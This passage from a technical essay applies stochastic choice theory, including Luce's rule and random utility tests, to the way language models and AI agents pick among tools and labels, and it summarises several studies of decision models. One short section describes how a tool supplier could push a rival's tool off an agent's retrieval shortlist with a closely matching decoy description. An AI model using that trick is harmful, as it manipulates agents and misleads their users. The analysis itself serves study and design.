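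Regularity and random utility differ more when the log contains only pairs, because regularity then rules out nothing, while random utility still rules out some patterns of choice. In *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality*, Border (2007) considers a chooser that prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, each with probability 3/4. Any ranking that places z above x must also place y above x or z above y. Those two events have probability 1/4 each, so z can rank above x with probability at most 1/2, which is less than the required 3/4. Border shows that a distribution over rankings can explain such a cycle as long as the common probability is between 1/3 and 2/3.

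Passing the test is weak evidence that an assistant has preferences. An assistant that ignores the tools and picks uniformly at random from every menu perfectly fits a random utility model that gives every ranking equal probability. But its picks from different menus would usually contradict one another, because most patterns of choice don't match any ranking. *Irrational Random Utility Models* proves more generally that a population containing at least some irrational choosers can reproduce almost any set of random utility probabilities.

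### Luce's ratio condition

When all probabilities are positive, Luce's constant-ratio condition is equivalent to giving each option a weight w and setting

p(x, A) = w(x) / (sum of w(y) over all y in A).

Any such rule is also a random utility model. Adding independent noise from the standard Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each weight, then picking the option with the highest total, gives the same choice probabilities.

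In the classic example of a random utility model that violates Luce's condition, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. If the commuter doesn't care about colour, the probability of driving should stay at 50% and each bus should get 25%. The ratio of driving to taking the red bus then doubles from 1 to 2. Luce's condition requires this ratio to stay at 1, so with the two buses equally likely, the commuter would have to drive only a third of the time.

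A distribution over four rankings, with probability 1/4 each, explains the commuter's choices:

- car, red bus, blue bus
- car, blue bus, red bus
- red bus, blue bus, car
- blue bus, red bus, car

Violating Luce's condition is reasonable here, because obeying it would make an assistant search too often. If an assistant split its calls evenly between search and the query, and a developer then registered the same search engine under a second name, obeying the condition would lead the assistant to search two-thirds of the time.

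Many studies of language models nevertheless assume the condition. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates what a model would pay for various features using a multinomial logit model, which is Luce's rule with weights that depend on the options' features. The study rejects a version that allows for several sets of preferences, on the grounds that the variation in one model's answers is sampling noise and not a stable difference between choosers. Some of the evidence below suggests otherwise.

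### The Block-Marschak inequalities

A developer can test for random utility without searching through all the rankings. For an option x in a menu D, the developer starts with p(x, D), the probability that the system chooses x from D, subtracts the probability of x on every menu that adds one option to D, adds back its probability on every menu that adds two, and continues with alternating signs. Saito (2019) explains in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models* that, under random utility, the result equals the probability of drawing a ranking in which everything outside D beats x and x beats everything else in D, so it cannot be negative. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak proved this in 1960. In 1978, Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, that if the result is not negative for any option and menu, some distribution over rankings explains the choices.

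For the query (q) on a full menu of search (s), query and code runner (r), there are four such numbers:

| Calculation | Probability that the query ranks |
|---|---|
| p(q, {s, q, r}) | first |
| p(q, {s, q}) − p(q, {s, q, r}) | below the code runner and above search |
| p(q, {q, r}) − p(q, {s, q, r}) | below search and above the code runner |
| 1 − p(q, {s, q}) − p(q, {q, r}) + p(q, {s, q, r}) | last |

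Suppose the assistant picks the query 55% of the time from {s, q} but 60% of the time from the full menu. The second row then gives the ranking "code runner, query, search" a probability of −5%, which is impossible.

With three options, the second and third rows just restate regularity. The last row follows from regularity, because it equals the total drop in the probabilities of search and the code runner when the menu grows from each one's pair with the query to all three tools. Regularity and random utility are therefore equivalent when a developer observes every menu that can be formed from three options. *An Axiomatization of Stochastic Utility* (Li 2021) uses this simplification for choices over two periods. With four or more options, the inequalities are stricter than regularity. For the assistant with four tools, starting from the menu of search and the query gives 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/3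 + 1/10, or about −6.7%, which violates the inequality because it is negative.

As with single picks, a developer also needs to know how badly the observed frequencies fail. The random utility probabilities form a polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners are the individual rankings. The size of the failure is the straight-line distance from the observed probabilities to the nearest point of this solid, computed over all options on all menus. Suppose that in the 55% and 60% example the full menu gives search 25% and the code runner 15%, and the other pairs cause no trouble. The nearest random utility probabilities then put the query at 57.1% on both menus, and the distance is about 0.046.

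### Two models choosing among 18 watches

Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) report the largest test of this kind on language models in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek's V4 Flash to choose among 18 Apple Watches that differed in features such as size, colour and price. They told each model that it was buying a watch for itself, had to pick exactly one, and should reply with only its number. The 8,807 menus included every pair and triple, plus a random 3% of the menus of each larger size. They gave each model every menu 2,000 times, shuffling the watches each time.

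Eighteen watches can be strictly ranked in about 6.4 quadrillion ways, but there are only 2,359,296 Block-Marschak inequalities to check. The inequalities require probabilities for every menu, including untested ones, so Chang and colleagues treat the missing probabilities as unknowns and let the algorithm choose the values that fit best. Their method took about two minutes per model, including 10,000 resamples of the data to measure uncertainty, while older methods had not finished after 24 hours.

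| Model | Distance | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.390 | 11.942 to 14.836 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.221 | 5.453 to 8.988 | 0.000 |

The test rejects random utility for both models, but we can conclude little from this alone, because with about 17.6 million queries per model a test can detect departures too small to matter. If a model's true probabilities fitted a random utility model exactly, sampling error would typically put the observed probabilities no more than about 2.1 away from the true ones. A real departure of about 2 would be enough for an interval as wide as those in the table to exclude zero. Spread evenly over the menus, a departure of that size would shift only one and a half percentage points from one watch to another on each menu. No real system is likely to be that close to the theory. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected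 Utility Maximization*, argues for graded measures for this reason.

The measured distances are well above that level. Dividing them by the square root of the number of menus gives about 0.14 per menu for GPT-6 Luna and 0.08 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. This is equivalent to moving about ten percentage points of probability from one watch to another on every menu for GPT-6 Luna, and about five for DeepSeek V4 Flash. But the failures may not be spread evenly. A complete switch from one watch to another on 90 of the 8,807 menus would also produce GPT-6 Luna's distance of 13.4. A developer would respond differently to these two patterns, but the total distance would be the same for both.

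The distance also depends on the number and size of the menus, so it cannot be compared across designs. But the two models faced the same menus, and GPT-6 Luna departs further from random utility. Chang and colleagues call this difference significant at the 10% level, because two separate 95% intervals are only guaranteed to both be right 90% of the time.

Rejection does not show why the models fail. Because the order is randomised, a habit of picking the first watch some fixed share of the time amounts to an occasional uniform draw and would not cause a violation, but a habit that gets stronger on long menus could. Suppose a model follows one ranking on short menus but picks at random from a menu of ten watches. It would never pick its lowest-ranked watch from a pair, but would pick it 10% of the time from the longer menu. This violates regularity even though the model's preferences never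 changed.

### Reading utilities from token probabilities

Sampling is unnecessary when a developer can see a model's scores. Before a language model produces each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns every possible token a score called a logit. It then picks a token with probability proportional to exp(logit / temperature), which is Luce's rule with the exponentials as weights. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses this to treat the logits as utilities. If a model must answer with a single letter, the difference between the logits for "A" and "B" measures how strongly it prefers one option to the other.

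Luce's ratio condition holds automatically within a single prompt. But adding an option changes the prompt, and the model then recomputes all its logits, so it takes an experiment to find out whether the ratio of A's probability to B's stays the same.

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. They read the logits of seven open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, and mostly estimated the probabilities of five proprietary models from repeated answers. They also presented menus with the labels swapped and averaged the results to remove any preference for a position. Each of their indices runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means full compliance:

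- All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity, because they always gave the higher probability to a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.
- All twelve scored 1.000 on continuity, which requires preferences to pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually changes into another.
- Transitivity ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for several models.
- The ratio condition ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B.

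The test of the ratio condition added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the original two. The index is 2/(1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the resulting change in the log odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. On a single menu, a score of 0.122 would mean that the odds had changed by a factor of 15, and a score of 0.920 that they had changed by about 17%.

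A fifteenfold change in the odds can be trivial, taking an option from 99.9% to 98.5%, or serious, taking it from 50% to 94%. The index therefore penalises models with strong preferences, whose logits are already far apart. The scale in the table below is Buchanan and Foster's estimate of how many logits a one-unit difference in utility produces. The third column shows how equally a model treats two identical portfolios labelled A and B.

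| Open-weight model | Scale | Identical options | Ratio condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position makes the odds fragile, because the models that treat identical options least equally also tend to violate the ratio condition most. Scale seems to fit the table better. The ratio score falls as scale rises, with only Gemma 2 out of order, whereas Ministral 3 has a strong position bias and still scores 0.824. Their own training experiment also supports this. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B towards the same risk attitude at scales of 1, 2 and 4, its ratio score fell from 0.948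 to 0.857 and then 0.496. Seven models are too few to settle which explanation is right, but a low ratio score does not show that a model's choices are erratic, since Buchanan and Foster find that the models' rankings stay fairly stable while the strength of their preferences changes.

Some of these changes probably violate regularity too, because the added portfolio is so poor. If a model never picks the third portfolio, the probabilities of the other two still sum to one, so any change in their ratio means one of them has risen. Unlike the commuter's blue bus, a useless portfolio gives the model no good reason to change the odds between the other two options.

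The results cover only portfolios and single-token answers, with no reasoning beforehand. An agent that deliberates before calling a tool may behave differently.

### Why the most frequent answer can mislead

A developer might prefer to avoid probabilities altogether by recording the assistant's most frequent pick on each menu and testing those picks for alpha. This can flag an assistant that fits a random utility model. Suppose each run follows one of three rankings, arranged like those of the three users in the earlier voting example:

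- search, query, code runner, with probability 40%
- query, code runner, search, with probability 30%
- code runner, search, query, with probability 30%

When offered the full menu, the assistant picks search most often, in 40% of runs. When offered only search and the code runner, it picks the code runner in 60% of runs. The most frequent picks violate alpha and form a cycle across the pairs, even though each run follows a ranking.

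The shortcut of comparing only the most frequent picks can also miss a real violation. Suppose an assistant picks the query 60% of the time from {search, query} and 90% of the time after the code runner is added. The query is the most frequent pick on both menus, so alpha holds under the shortcut, even though adding a tool the assistant rarely picks has raised the query's probability by 30 percentage points.

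Near-ties create a third problem. If the assistant's true probability of picking search over the query is 55%, it will still pick the query more often than search in about a quarter of 20-run tests. PrefGraph's sampling test avoided this problem by working with the frequencies themselves.

The most frequent answers can form cycles. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of jokes, cities, isotopes and potential victims of a runaway car. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B more often chose to sacrifice a male athlete than a male executive, and the executive than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. For nearly every combination of model and task, the results ruled out a single ranking with independent noise added to each option's score. The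 inconsistencies remained when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

Chawla and colleagues use "random utility models" to mean models with a single ranking plus noise. The term usually also covers a fixed distribution over several rankings, which can produce cycles within limits like those Border derived. In many of the cases Chawla and colleagues studied, a mixture of several rankings predicted the AI models' choices better than one noisy ranking did. A developer who averaged the answers, or kept only the most frequent one, would have missed those rankings.

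## How adding an option changes the scores of the others

Many AI systems use a decision model for simple choices. The model takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option in one pass, without written reasoning. A bank might use one to decide whether a customer's message concerns card terms, a wire transfer or a cash machine. How the model computes its scores largely determines whether adding a fourth option can change its choice among the first three.

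### Scoring options alone or together

A model that scores options separately computes one number per option, using only the request and that option's text. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax, which is Luce's rule with exp(score) as each option's weight. Adding an option lowers the probabilities of the others but doesn't change their scores. Their ranking for a given request therefore stays the same, so a system that returns the top-scoring option satisfies alpha.

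A model that scores options jointly has the whole menu of options in its input. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, an operation called attention computes each token's representation partly from other tokens, so the score for the database query can depend on whether the code runner is on the menu. Suppose the query scores 2.0 and search scores 1.8. If adding the code runner changes these scores to 1.9 and 2.1, the model switches from the query to search. A joint model may keep the same ranking on every menu, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

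*Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result about odds. Suppose a model gives every option a positive probability. Its probabilities ignore the order of the list and keep Luce's ratios (the odds between any two options) fixed as other options are added or removed if and only if they are a softmax over scores that each depend only on the request and one option. A fixed ranking requires less than fixed ratios. For example, a developer could score a whole catalogue of twenty tools jointly and then delete the unavailable ones, which would satisfy alpha as long as the catalogue stayed the same.

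A model can score options separately without a separate pass for each one. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) describes tree attention, in which the options are parallel branches after a shared text. Tokens in one branch cannot attend to tokens in another, and all branches start at the same position, so the order of the list has no effect either.

### The Jev study

Jev is a commercial decision model that TypeSafe introduced in September 2026. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested it with 299,463 calls, which cost about seven dollars. They pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses, test items and analysis code before the first measurement.

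Rajput and colleagues tested Jev on 2,500 short texts: bank customers' messages, requests to a general assistant, and news stories. For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that Jev had rated highest in a preliminary run. The researchers asked Jev to choose between A and B, then added a third label, C. C was an unrelated topic, a random label from the same set, a label similar to A, a label similar to B, or a paraphrase of B.

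They measured changes in the log-odds, ln(P(A)/P(B)), in nats. A shift of one nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. A shift of 0.20 nats would turn even odds into 55 to 45, and 0.52 nats would turn them into 63 to 37.

Adding an option can also move the others to new positions, so Rajput and colleagues tried all six orders of the three labels. In their main comparison, they put C last and averaged over both orders of A and B.

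Jev also returns slightly different probabilities when it receives the same call twice, which makes every shift look larger than it is. To correct for this, they ran each option set twice and computed

y = (measured shift)² − (n₃² + n₂²)/2,

where n₃ and n₂ are the differences between the two runs with three and with two options. If the noise is independent from call to call, the average of y equals the average squared true shift. They analysed the 647 texts for which Jev gave both A and B at least 5%.

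All five kinds of added option changed the odds between the original options. On the bank and assistant texts, the root-mean-square shift (the typical size of the change, ignoring direction) was 0.20 to 0.23 nats for an unrelated topic, 0.24 to 0.32 for a similar label and 0.43 to 0.52 for a paraphrase. Run-to-run noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. The unrelated topic received at most 0.1% of the probability. Adding a news topic should not change the odds between two banking labels, so this shift is a fault, though a small one.

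The paraphrase test compared two theories of choice. Luce's condition predicts that adding the paraphrase takes probability from both A and B, in proportion to the probabilities they already had. The second theory is elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1972. In this model, a chooser repeatedly picks a feature and discards the options that lack it. A paraphrase has the same features as the original, so the model predicts that it takes probability only from the original, as the blue bus does from the red one.

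| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, before | 66% | 34% | |
| Luce's prediction | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Elimination by aspects | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Jev, after | 64% | 24% | 12% |

Jev's result lies between the two predictions. The correct label's score barely falls, as a user would want, so the largest measured shift is also the most reasonable. But Jev scores the paraphrase only about half as high as the original wording, although the two mean the same thing.

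The distortion grew as Rajput and colleagues lengthened the list. When they added unrelated labels, the typical shift was 0.26 nats at four options, 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. When they added labels from the same subject, the shift at 255 options was smaller, at 0.80 nats. But putting up to 128 unrelated questions in the same call changed the average probability of A by less than 0.001. Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev encodes a question's options together, although TypeSafe has not published the details.

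They ran the same tests on Kev-4B, which scores each option separately, and on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a general language model that received all the options in its prompt. The accuracies below are for texts where the choice had been difficult for Jev, and the ranges at 255 options cover both kinds of padding.

| System | Shift from one added option (nats) | Accuracy, 2 options | Accuracy, 255 options |
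|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 | 74.7% | 57.8–59.2% |
| Jev | 0.20–0.56 | 72.9% | 62.7–67.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 | 54.9% | 49.7–51.0% |

Kev-4B's odds barely changed, but it lost more accuracy than Jev on long lists. Joint scoring may help Jev there, but the systems also differ in training, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether it does.

### Similarity, attraction and compromise

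Psychologists distinguish three ways in which a new option changes people's choices. In the attraction effect, adding a clearly worse version of an option makes the original more popular. In the similarity effect, the new option takes most of its share from options that resemble it. In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes the option that now lies in the middle more popular.

The Jev study measures the effect of similarity most carefully. Adding a label that resembled the wrong answer moved the odds towards the correct one by 0.10 nats on average, and adding a paraphrase of that answer moved them by 0.36. However, adding a label that resembled the correct answer did not detectably reduce the correct answer's odds.

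Most of the evidence for attraction shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found all three effects in several GPT models, along with repulsion, the reverse of attraction. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) simulated commuters with a language model. In two of three settings, only 1 to 2% of the commuters took an inferior road, but its presence shifted traffic towards the road that was better than it in every respect.

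He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, also report attraction as one of the biases they found in four models from OpenAI and Meta. But in their smartphone scenarios, the supposedly inferior phone can cost $600 when the others cost $800 or $900. Choosing a cheaper phone with a weaker battery isn't irrational, so some of these scenarios don't test attraction.

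Of the three effects, the compromise effect is the hardest to separate from the order of the list. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked models to choose among three paint colours or three CVs in every possible order. GPT-4o-mini always picked the middle colour in the list for one group of colours, and it favoured the middle CV in three of four quality groups. PrefGraph attributed the same model's hiring reversals to a compromise effect. If the actions were listed from least to most favourable, a tendency to pick the middle entry would also produce those reversals.

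Order effects can be much larger than the set effects in the Jev study. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), listing a product first raised GPT-4.1 Nano's preference for it by 90 percentage points and lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 35. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted its bias from the bottom row of a shopping page to the top row. Because a menu is a set, reordering its options doesn't create a different menu, so neither result shows whether choices from different menus are consistent.

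Fixing the order of the options does not remove set effects. Teng and colleagues trained two models on alphabetically sorted lists, and adding one irrelevant option still moved 2 to 3% of answers from one original option to another. The wording of the prompt can also change choices. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) found that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure as when it suggested a practical purchase, although neither product changed. Scoring each option separately would not prevent this, because the prompt affects every option's score.

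### Which shifts change the choice

A shift in the log-odds between two options breaks alpha only if it is large enough to reverse their order. A shift of 0.3 nats can do this only if the leading option has less than 57% of their combined probability. For a shift of one nat, the limit is 73%.

Large shifts in the scores can therefore leave the top answer unchanged. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a model answering a survey question about how important family is. The model gives "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%. When the researcher removes "not at all important", which had little probability, the figures become 75% and 15%. The log odds between the two answers change by almost 0.9 nats. Alpha holds because the top answer is the same, but regularity fails because including the extra answer raises "very important" from 75% to 84%.

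In a more serious case, *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) tested Laya, a small open decision model that scores options jointly, on a bank customer's question about a credit card's interest rate and annual fee. Laya gave "card terms" 91% and "ATM locator" 3%. Adding five paraphrases of the ATM option lowered "card terms" to 17% and raised the original ATM option to 58%. The log-odds between these two options shifted by about 4.7 nats, and the change in Laya's top choice violated alpha. If Laya had scored options separately, five exact copies of the ATM option would have lowered "card terms" only to 79%.

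Adding five paraphrases of a wrong option to each of 100 questions that Laya had answered correctly raised a wrong score above the correct one in 32. Some of these reversals may be consistent with alpha, because the new winner can be one of the added paraphrases. Scoring options separately does not prevent this. Ahmmed and Tuhin also tested a model that does this, and its accuracy with five paraphrases was only 57%, because each new wording gave a wrong answer another chance to score highly.

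Reversals are less common when the added option is ordinary. In the Jev study, adding a label other than a paraphrase changed the top choice for 5 to 6% of bank messages, compared with about 1% when the researchers repeated the question. Unrelated labels received almost no probability, so nearly all the changes they caused must have been switches between A and B, which violate alpha. A paraphrase changed the top choice for 15% of messages, but that figure includes cases where Jev picked the paraphrase.

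Teng and colleagues counted only answers that moved from one original option to another. They added irrelevant options either one at a time or by trying ten and keeping the most disruptive, as an attacker might. They applied Prism-1, their own design that scores options separately, to the same two open models.

| System | One irrelevant option | Most disruptive of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, trained, joint | 3.3% | 11.7% |
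| Qwen3-8B, trained, joint | 2.7% | 11.6% |
| Jev | | 10.9% |
| Mercury Decide | | 16.0% |
| Prism-1, both models | 0% | 0% |

Repeating the identical question accounted for 5.1 points of Jev's figure but only 1.5 points of the figure for Mercury Decide, another commercial model. Some of the remaining changes come from the order of the options, because Teng and colleagues inserted the new ones at random positions.

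*Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) studied Laya with up to 35 options. It compared Laya's choices from full lists of 12 or 24 options with its choices from pairs. The share of full lists on which Laya chose the correct option differed by at most 4.7 percentage points from the share on which that option won every pair. This small difference overstates Laya's consistency, because errors in opposite directions cancel. On 6 to 22% of individual lists, the correct option either won the full list despite losing a pair, or lost the full list despite winning every pair. Both patterns violate alpha. The order of the options probably explains many of these violations. On one set of questions, 16% of lists showed a violation, but reordering the full list alone changed 12% of the answers.

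Khan and colleagues also found that each doubling of the list moved Laya's odds towards the correct answer by 0.24 to 2.07 nats. The 2.07 figure is for a version of Laya that divides its scores by five before computing probabilities, so its reported odds moved by about 0.4 nats. Unrelated padding moved Jev's odds away from the correct answer, so longer lists do not always have the same effect.

A developer can therefore expect one ordinary added option to reverse a few percent of a joint model's choices, mostly close ones. For most other decisions, only the probabilities change. These changes still matter if an agent acts only above a fixed confidence level, because a shift of 0.3 nats can move a probability of 70% to anywhere between about 63% and 76%. Since joint scoring alone can produce these reversals, a single reversal is weak evidence that a model has a hidden second objective.

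### The price of scoring options separately

Rajput and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no retraining. They asked Jev a yes/no question about each option and took the option with the highest probability of "yes". Adding options changed the ratios between these probabilities by less than 0.02 nats, but Jev was right 8.7 percentage points less often than with the ordinary question. With 128 options, its accuracy was 69.3%, against 84.9% for the ordinary question. The researchers recommend using the ordinary question to pick an answer and the yes/no questions to get scores that are comparable across lists. An agent that follows this advice keeps the accuracy of the ordinary question, but its choices still depend on which options are listed.

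Models trained to score options separately lose much less accuracy. With the same training data, Prism-1 was 0.9 points less accurate than joint scoring on Gemma and 0.1 points more accurate on Qwen. Letting the options in Prism-1 attend to one another lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. But Prism-1 was about four points less accurate than joint scoring on a benchmark it had no training data for, so separate scoring may transfer less well to new tasks.

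In *Joint or Per-Option?*, Stekel (2026) compared the two designs in a model with 32 million parameters. At roughly equal training compute, separate scoring was 2.8 points better on a scale that corrects for guessing. This advantage appeared only when the model had already learned to score one document at a time for a search engine. When the model started from a general text encoder, neither design was clearly better. Stekel's version of separate scoring also reprocessed the request for every option, which took 5 to 13 times as many passes. Prism-1 avoids this by using separate branches.

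Some questions do require comparison, because a model cannot judge "none of the above" or "the odd one out" without the other options. Language models that grade written answers agree better with human judgements when they compare two answers at a time than when they score each alone, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), although comparing also makes them more sensitive to length and tone.

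*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) combines the two designs in a method called Runoff. The model first scores every option alone and keeps the best few. It then compares those jointly, averaging over rotated orders so that each option appears in every position. A new option can affect this comparison only if it is one of those kept. It then displaces another option and can change which of the remaining ones wins.

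## Shortlists and misread menus

When an agent has hundreds of tools, the model that chooses among them rarely sees them all. A retriever, a fast program that scores each tool's description against the user's request, passes the model a shortlist, and the model chooses only from that. The agent as a whole can violate alpha even if both the retriever and the model follow stable rankings.

### Two rankings in sequence

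Suppose a user wants to know how many orders shipped in March, and the menu holds an order tracker (a), a database query (b) and a monthly report (c). The retriever ranks the tools by how closely their wording matches the request, in the order a, b, c, and sends the top two to the model. The model prefers c to b, because the report already contains the total, and b to a. When all three tools are on the menu, the model receives only a and b, so it picks b. When an administrator removes a, the model receives b and c and picks c. The agent chose b from all three tools but not from {b, c}, which violates alpha.

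The same thing can happen with a shortlist of any length k of two or more. Removing a tool that the retriever left out changes nothing, because the top k stay the same. Removing a shortlisted tool that the model rejected lets in the tool ranked k + 1, and the pick changes exactly when the model prefers that tool to its original pick. A shortlist of one causes no violation, because the retriever alone then makes the choice.

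Adding option a to the menu {b, c} made the outcome worse by the model's own ranking. *When more is less* (Lleras, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2017) studies this effect in people who consider only some of their options. A tool supplier can also use the effect to hurt a rival by adding a tool whose description closely matches common requests. This can push the rival's tool off the shortlist even if the model never picks the new one.

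### Fixed and relative cut-offs

A retriever could instead forward every tool that scores above a fixed cut-off, so that whether a tool passes doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. If the model ranks x highest among the tools that pass from a large menu, x also ranks highest among those that pass from any subset of that menu containing x. Alpha therefore holds as long as at least one tool passes.

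If no tool passes, the result depends on the fallback. Sending the model the whole menu preserves a stable ranking, with all the tools that pass first and the rest after them, each group in the model's order. Sending only the two highest-scoring tools brings the original problem back.

A relative cut-off keeps every tool whose score is close to the best score on the menu. Suppose tools a, b and c score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The table shows which tool the agent picks under each of three filters, with the same model making the final choice each time.

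| Menu | Top two | At least 0.75 | Within 0.15 of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | b | b | b |
| {b, c} | c | b | c |
| {a, c} | c | a | a |
| {a, b, c} | b | b | b |
| Alpha | fails | passes | fails |
| Gamma | fails | passes | passes |

The fixed cut-off makes the agent consistent, but the agent never uses the tool the model ranks highest if another tool passes the cut-off. The relative cut-off produces a cycle in which the agent picks b over a, a over c, and c over b.

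*Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) analyses choosers of this last kind. In its "rational shortlist method", a chooser applies two criteria in a fixed order, using the first to discard any option that another on the menu beats and the second to select from what remains. In one example, an arbitrator discards any allocation that another improves on for someone without harming anyone else, then picks the fairest of the rest. This procedure can also produce a cycle, yet Manzini and Mariotti call it an entirely reasonable way to decide.

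A chooser that returns one option fits the shortlist method if and only if its choices satisfy gamma and a weakened form of the weak axiom. Under the weakened axiom, if the chooser picks x from the pair of x and y, and also picks x from a larger menu containing both, it doesn't pick y from any menu that includes both and is drawn from the larger one.

The top-two agent fails the gamma condition because it picks c from both pairs that contain c but not from the full menu. Manzini and Mariotti prove that adding more criteria cannot explain such a pattern. For each rival of c, the earliest criterion that compares the two must favour c, or c would lose that pair. No criterion can then eliminate c from the full menu. This argument does not apply to the top-two filter, because the filter counts places instead of comparing pairs. It drops c when a and b are both present, although neither alone would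 exclude c.

Manzini and Mariotti also show that choices that don't fit a strict ranking always include either a cycle among pairs or an option that beats every other option on some menu in pairwise choices but isn't chosen from the full menu. A developer who knows only the agent's picks can use the second pattern to rule out elimination by any fixed sequence of pairwise criteria, which is evidence against a relative cut-off. The pattern is compatible with a top-k shortlist, but also with a model that scores its options jointly.

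### Inferring preferences when the shortlist is hidden

A tester who cannot see the shortlist has to assume something about it, because if it could always have contained only the chosen option, any record of choices would fit any preferences. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) assumes that removing an option the chooser had not considered does not change which options the chooser considers. Formally, if Γ(S) is the set the chooser considers from menu S, then Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is in S but not in Γ(S). The paper calls such a Γ an attention filter. Top-k shortlists and the relative cut-off above both satisfy this condition.

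Under this assumption, if a chooser picks x but changes its pick when another option, y, is removed, it must have considered y. Since it picked x anyway, it prefers x to y. Choices fit the theory if and only if the preferences inferred this way contain no cycle.

In the top-two example, removing a from the full menu changes the pick from b to c, so the model prefers b to a. No other removal gives any information, so the tester cannot place c. The rankings c, b, a; b, c, a; and b, a, c all remain possible. The relative cut-off leads to the same conclusion. In PrefGraph's hiring example, the reversal would show only that GPT-4o-mini ranked hold above automatic rejection, not whether it preferred hold or a phone screen.

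Counting how often each option is picked can give the wrong answer about what the chooser prefers. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a supermarket with two aisles that hold two products each, and a customer who visits only the first aisle. The customer prefers t to x, x to z, and z to y. The staff put y and z in the first aisle whenever they are in stock, and x and y are too bulky to share an aisle.

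1. With all four products in stock, the customer sees y and z and picks z.
2. When y sells out, x moves to the first aisle and the customer picks x.
3. When z sells out too, t moves up and the customer picks t.

The second step shows that the customer prefers z to y, and the third shows that they prefer x to z. So they prefer x to y, even though they never buy x while y is in stock. An agent's usage statistics could mislead a developer in the same way if one tool keeps another off the shortlist.

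Perfectly consistent choices are the least informative under this theory. The chooser may have considered everything and followed its preferences, or may have considered only what it picked. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) treats this as a serious practical problem, because much of the available data is consistent. It proposes assuming that the chooser always considers at least two options, which Masatlioglu and colleagues also discuss. The chooser must then consider both options in every pair, so its choices from pairs reveal its whole ranking. A developer can check in the code whether a retriever always passes at least two tools to the model. Testing the top-two agent on pairs gives the model's true ranking of c, then b, then a.

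The picks can even reveal the length of the shortlist. Geng and Ozbay (2019), in *Choice with Limited Capacity*, study choosers who consider everything on short menus and start eliminating options when a menu exceeds their capacity. They recover the capacity from the smallest menu on which the pick conflicts with choices from pairs. Their choosers eliminate options by pairwise comparison, but the idea also works for a top-k retriever with k of at least two:

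- On menus of up to k tools, the model sees everything, so its picks agree with its choices from pairs.
- Suppose that on some longer menu the model picks x while the retriever hides a tool y that the model prefers. The k shortlisted tools plus y form a menu of k + 1 tools with the same shortlist, so the model picks x there too.

The smallest conflicting menu therefore has exactly k + 1 tools, if the log covers every menu and contains at least one conflict. In the example it has three tools, so k = 2, but this calculation assumes a top-k shortlist. *Choosing two finalists and the winner* (Bajraj and Ülkü, 2015) gives conditions for testing that assumption when k is two and only the winner is visible, but leaves the problem open for longer shortlists.

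### Agents that misread the menu

In limited-attention models, the chooser considers only options that are on the menu. Kops and Tsakas (2026) drop this assumption in *Choice via AI*. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for the most interesting paper on political polarization from the economics literature. The agent interprets "economics literature" too broadly and recommends a paper from a political science journal.

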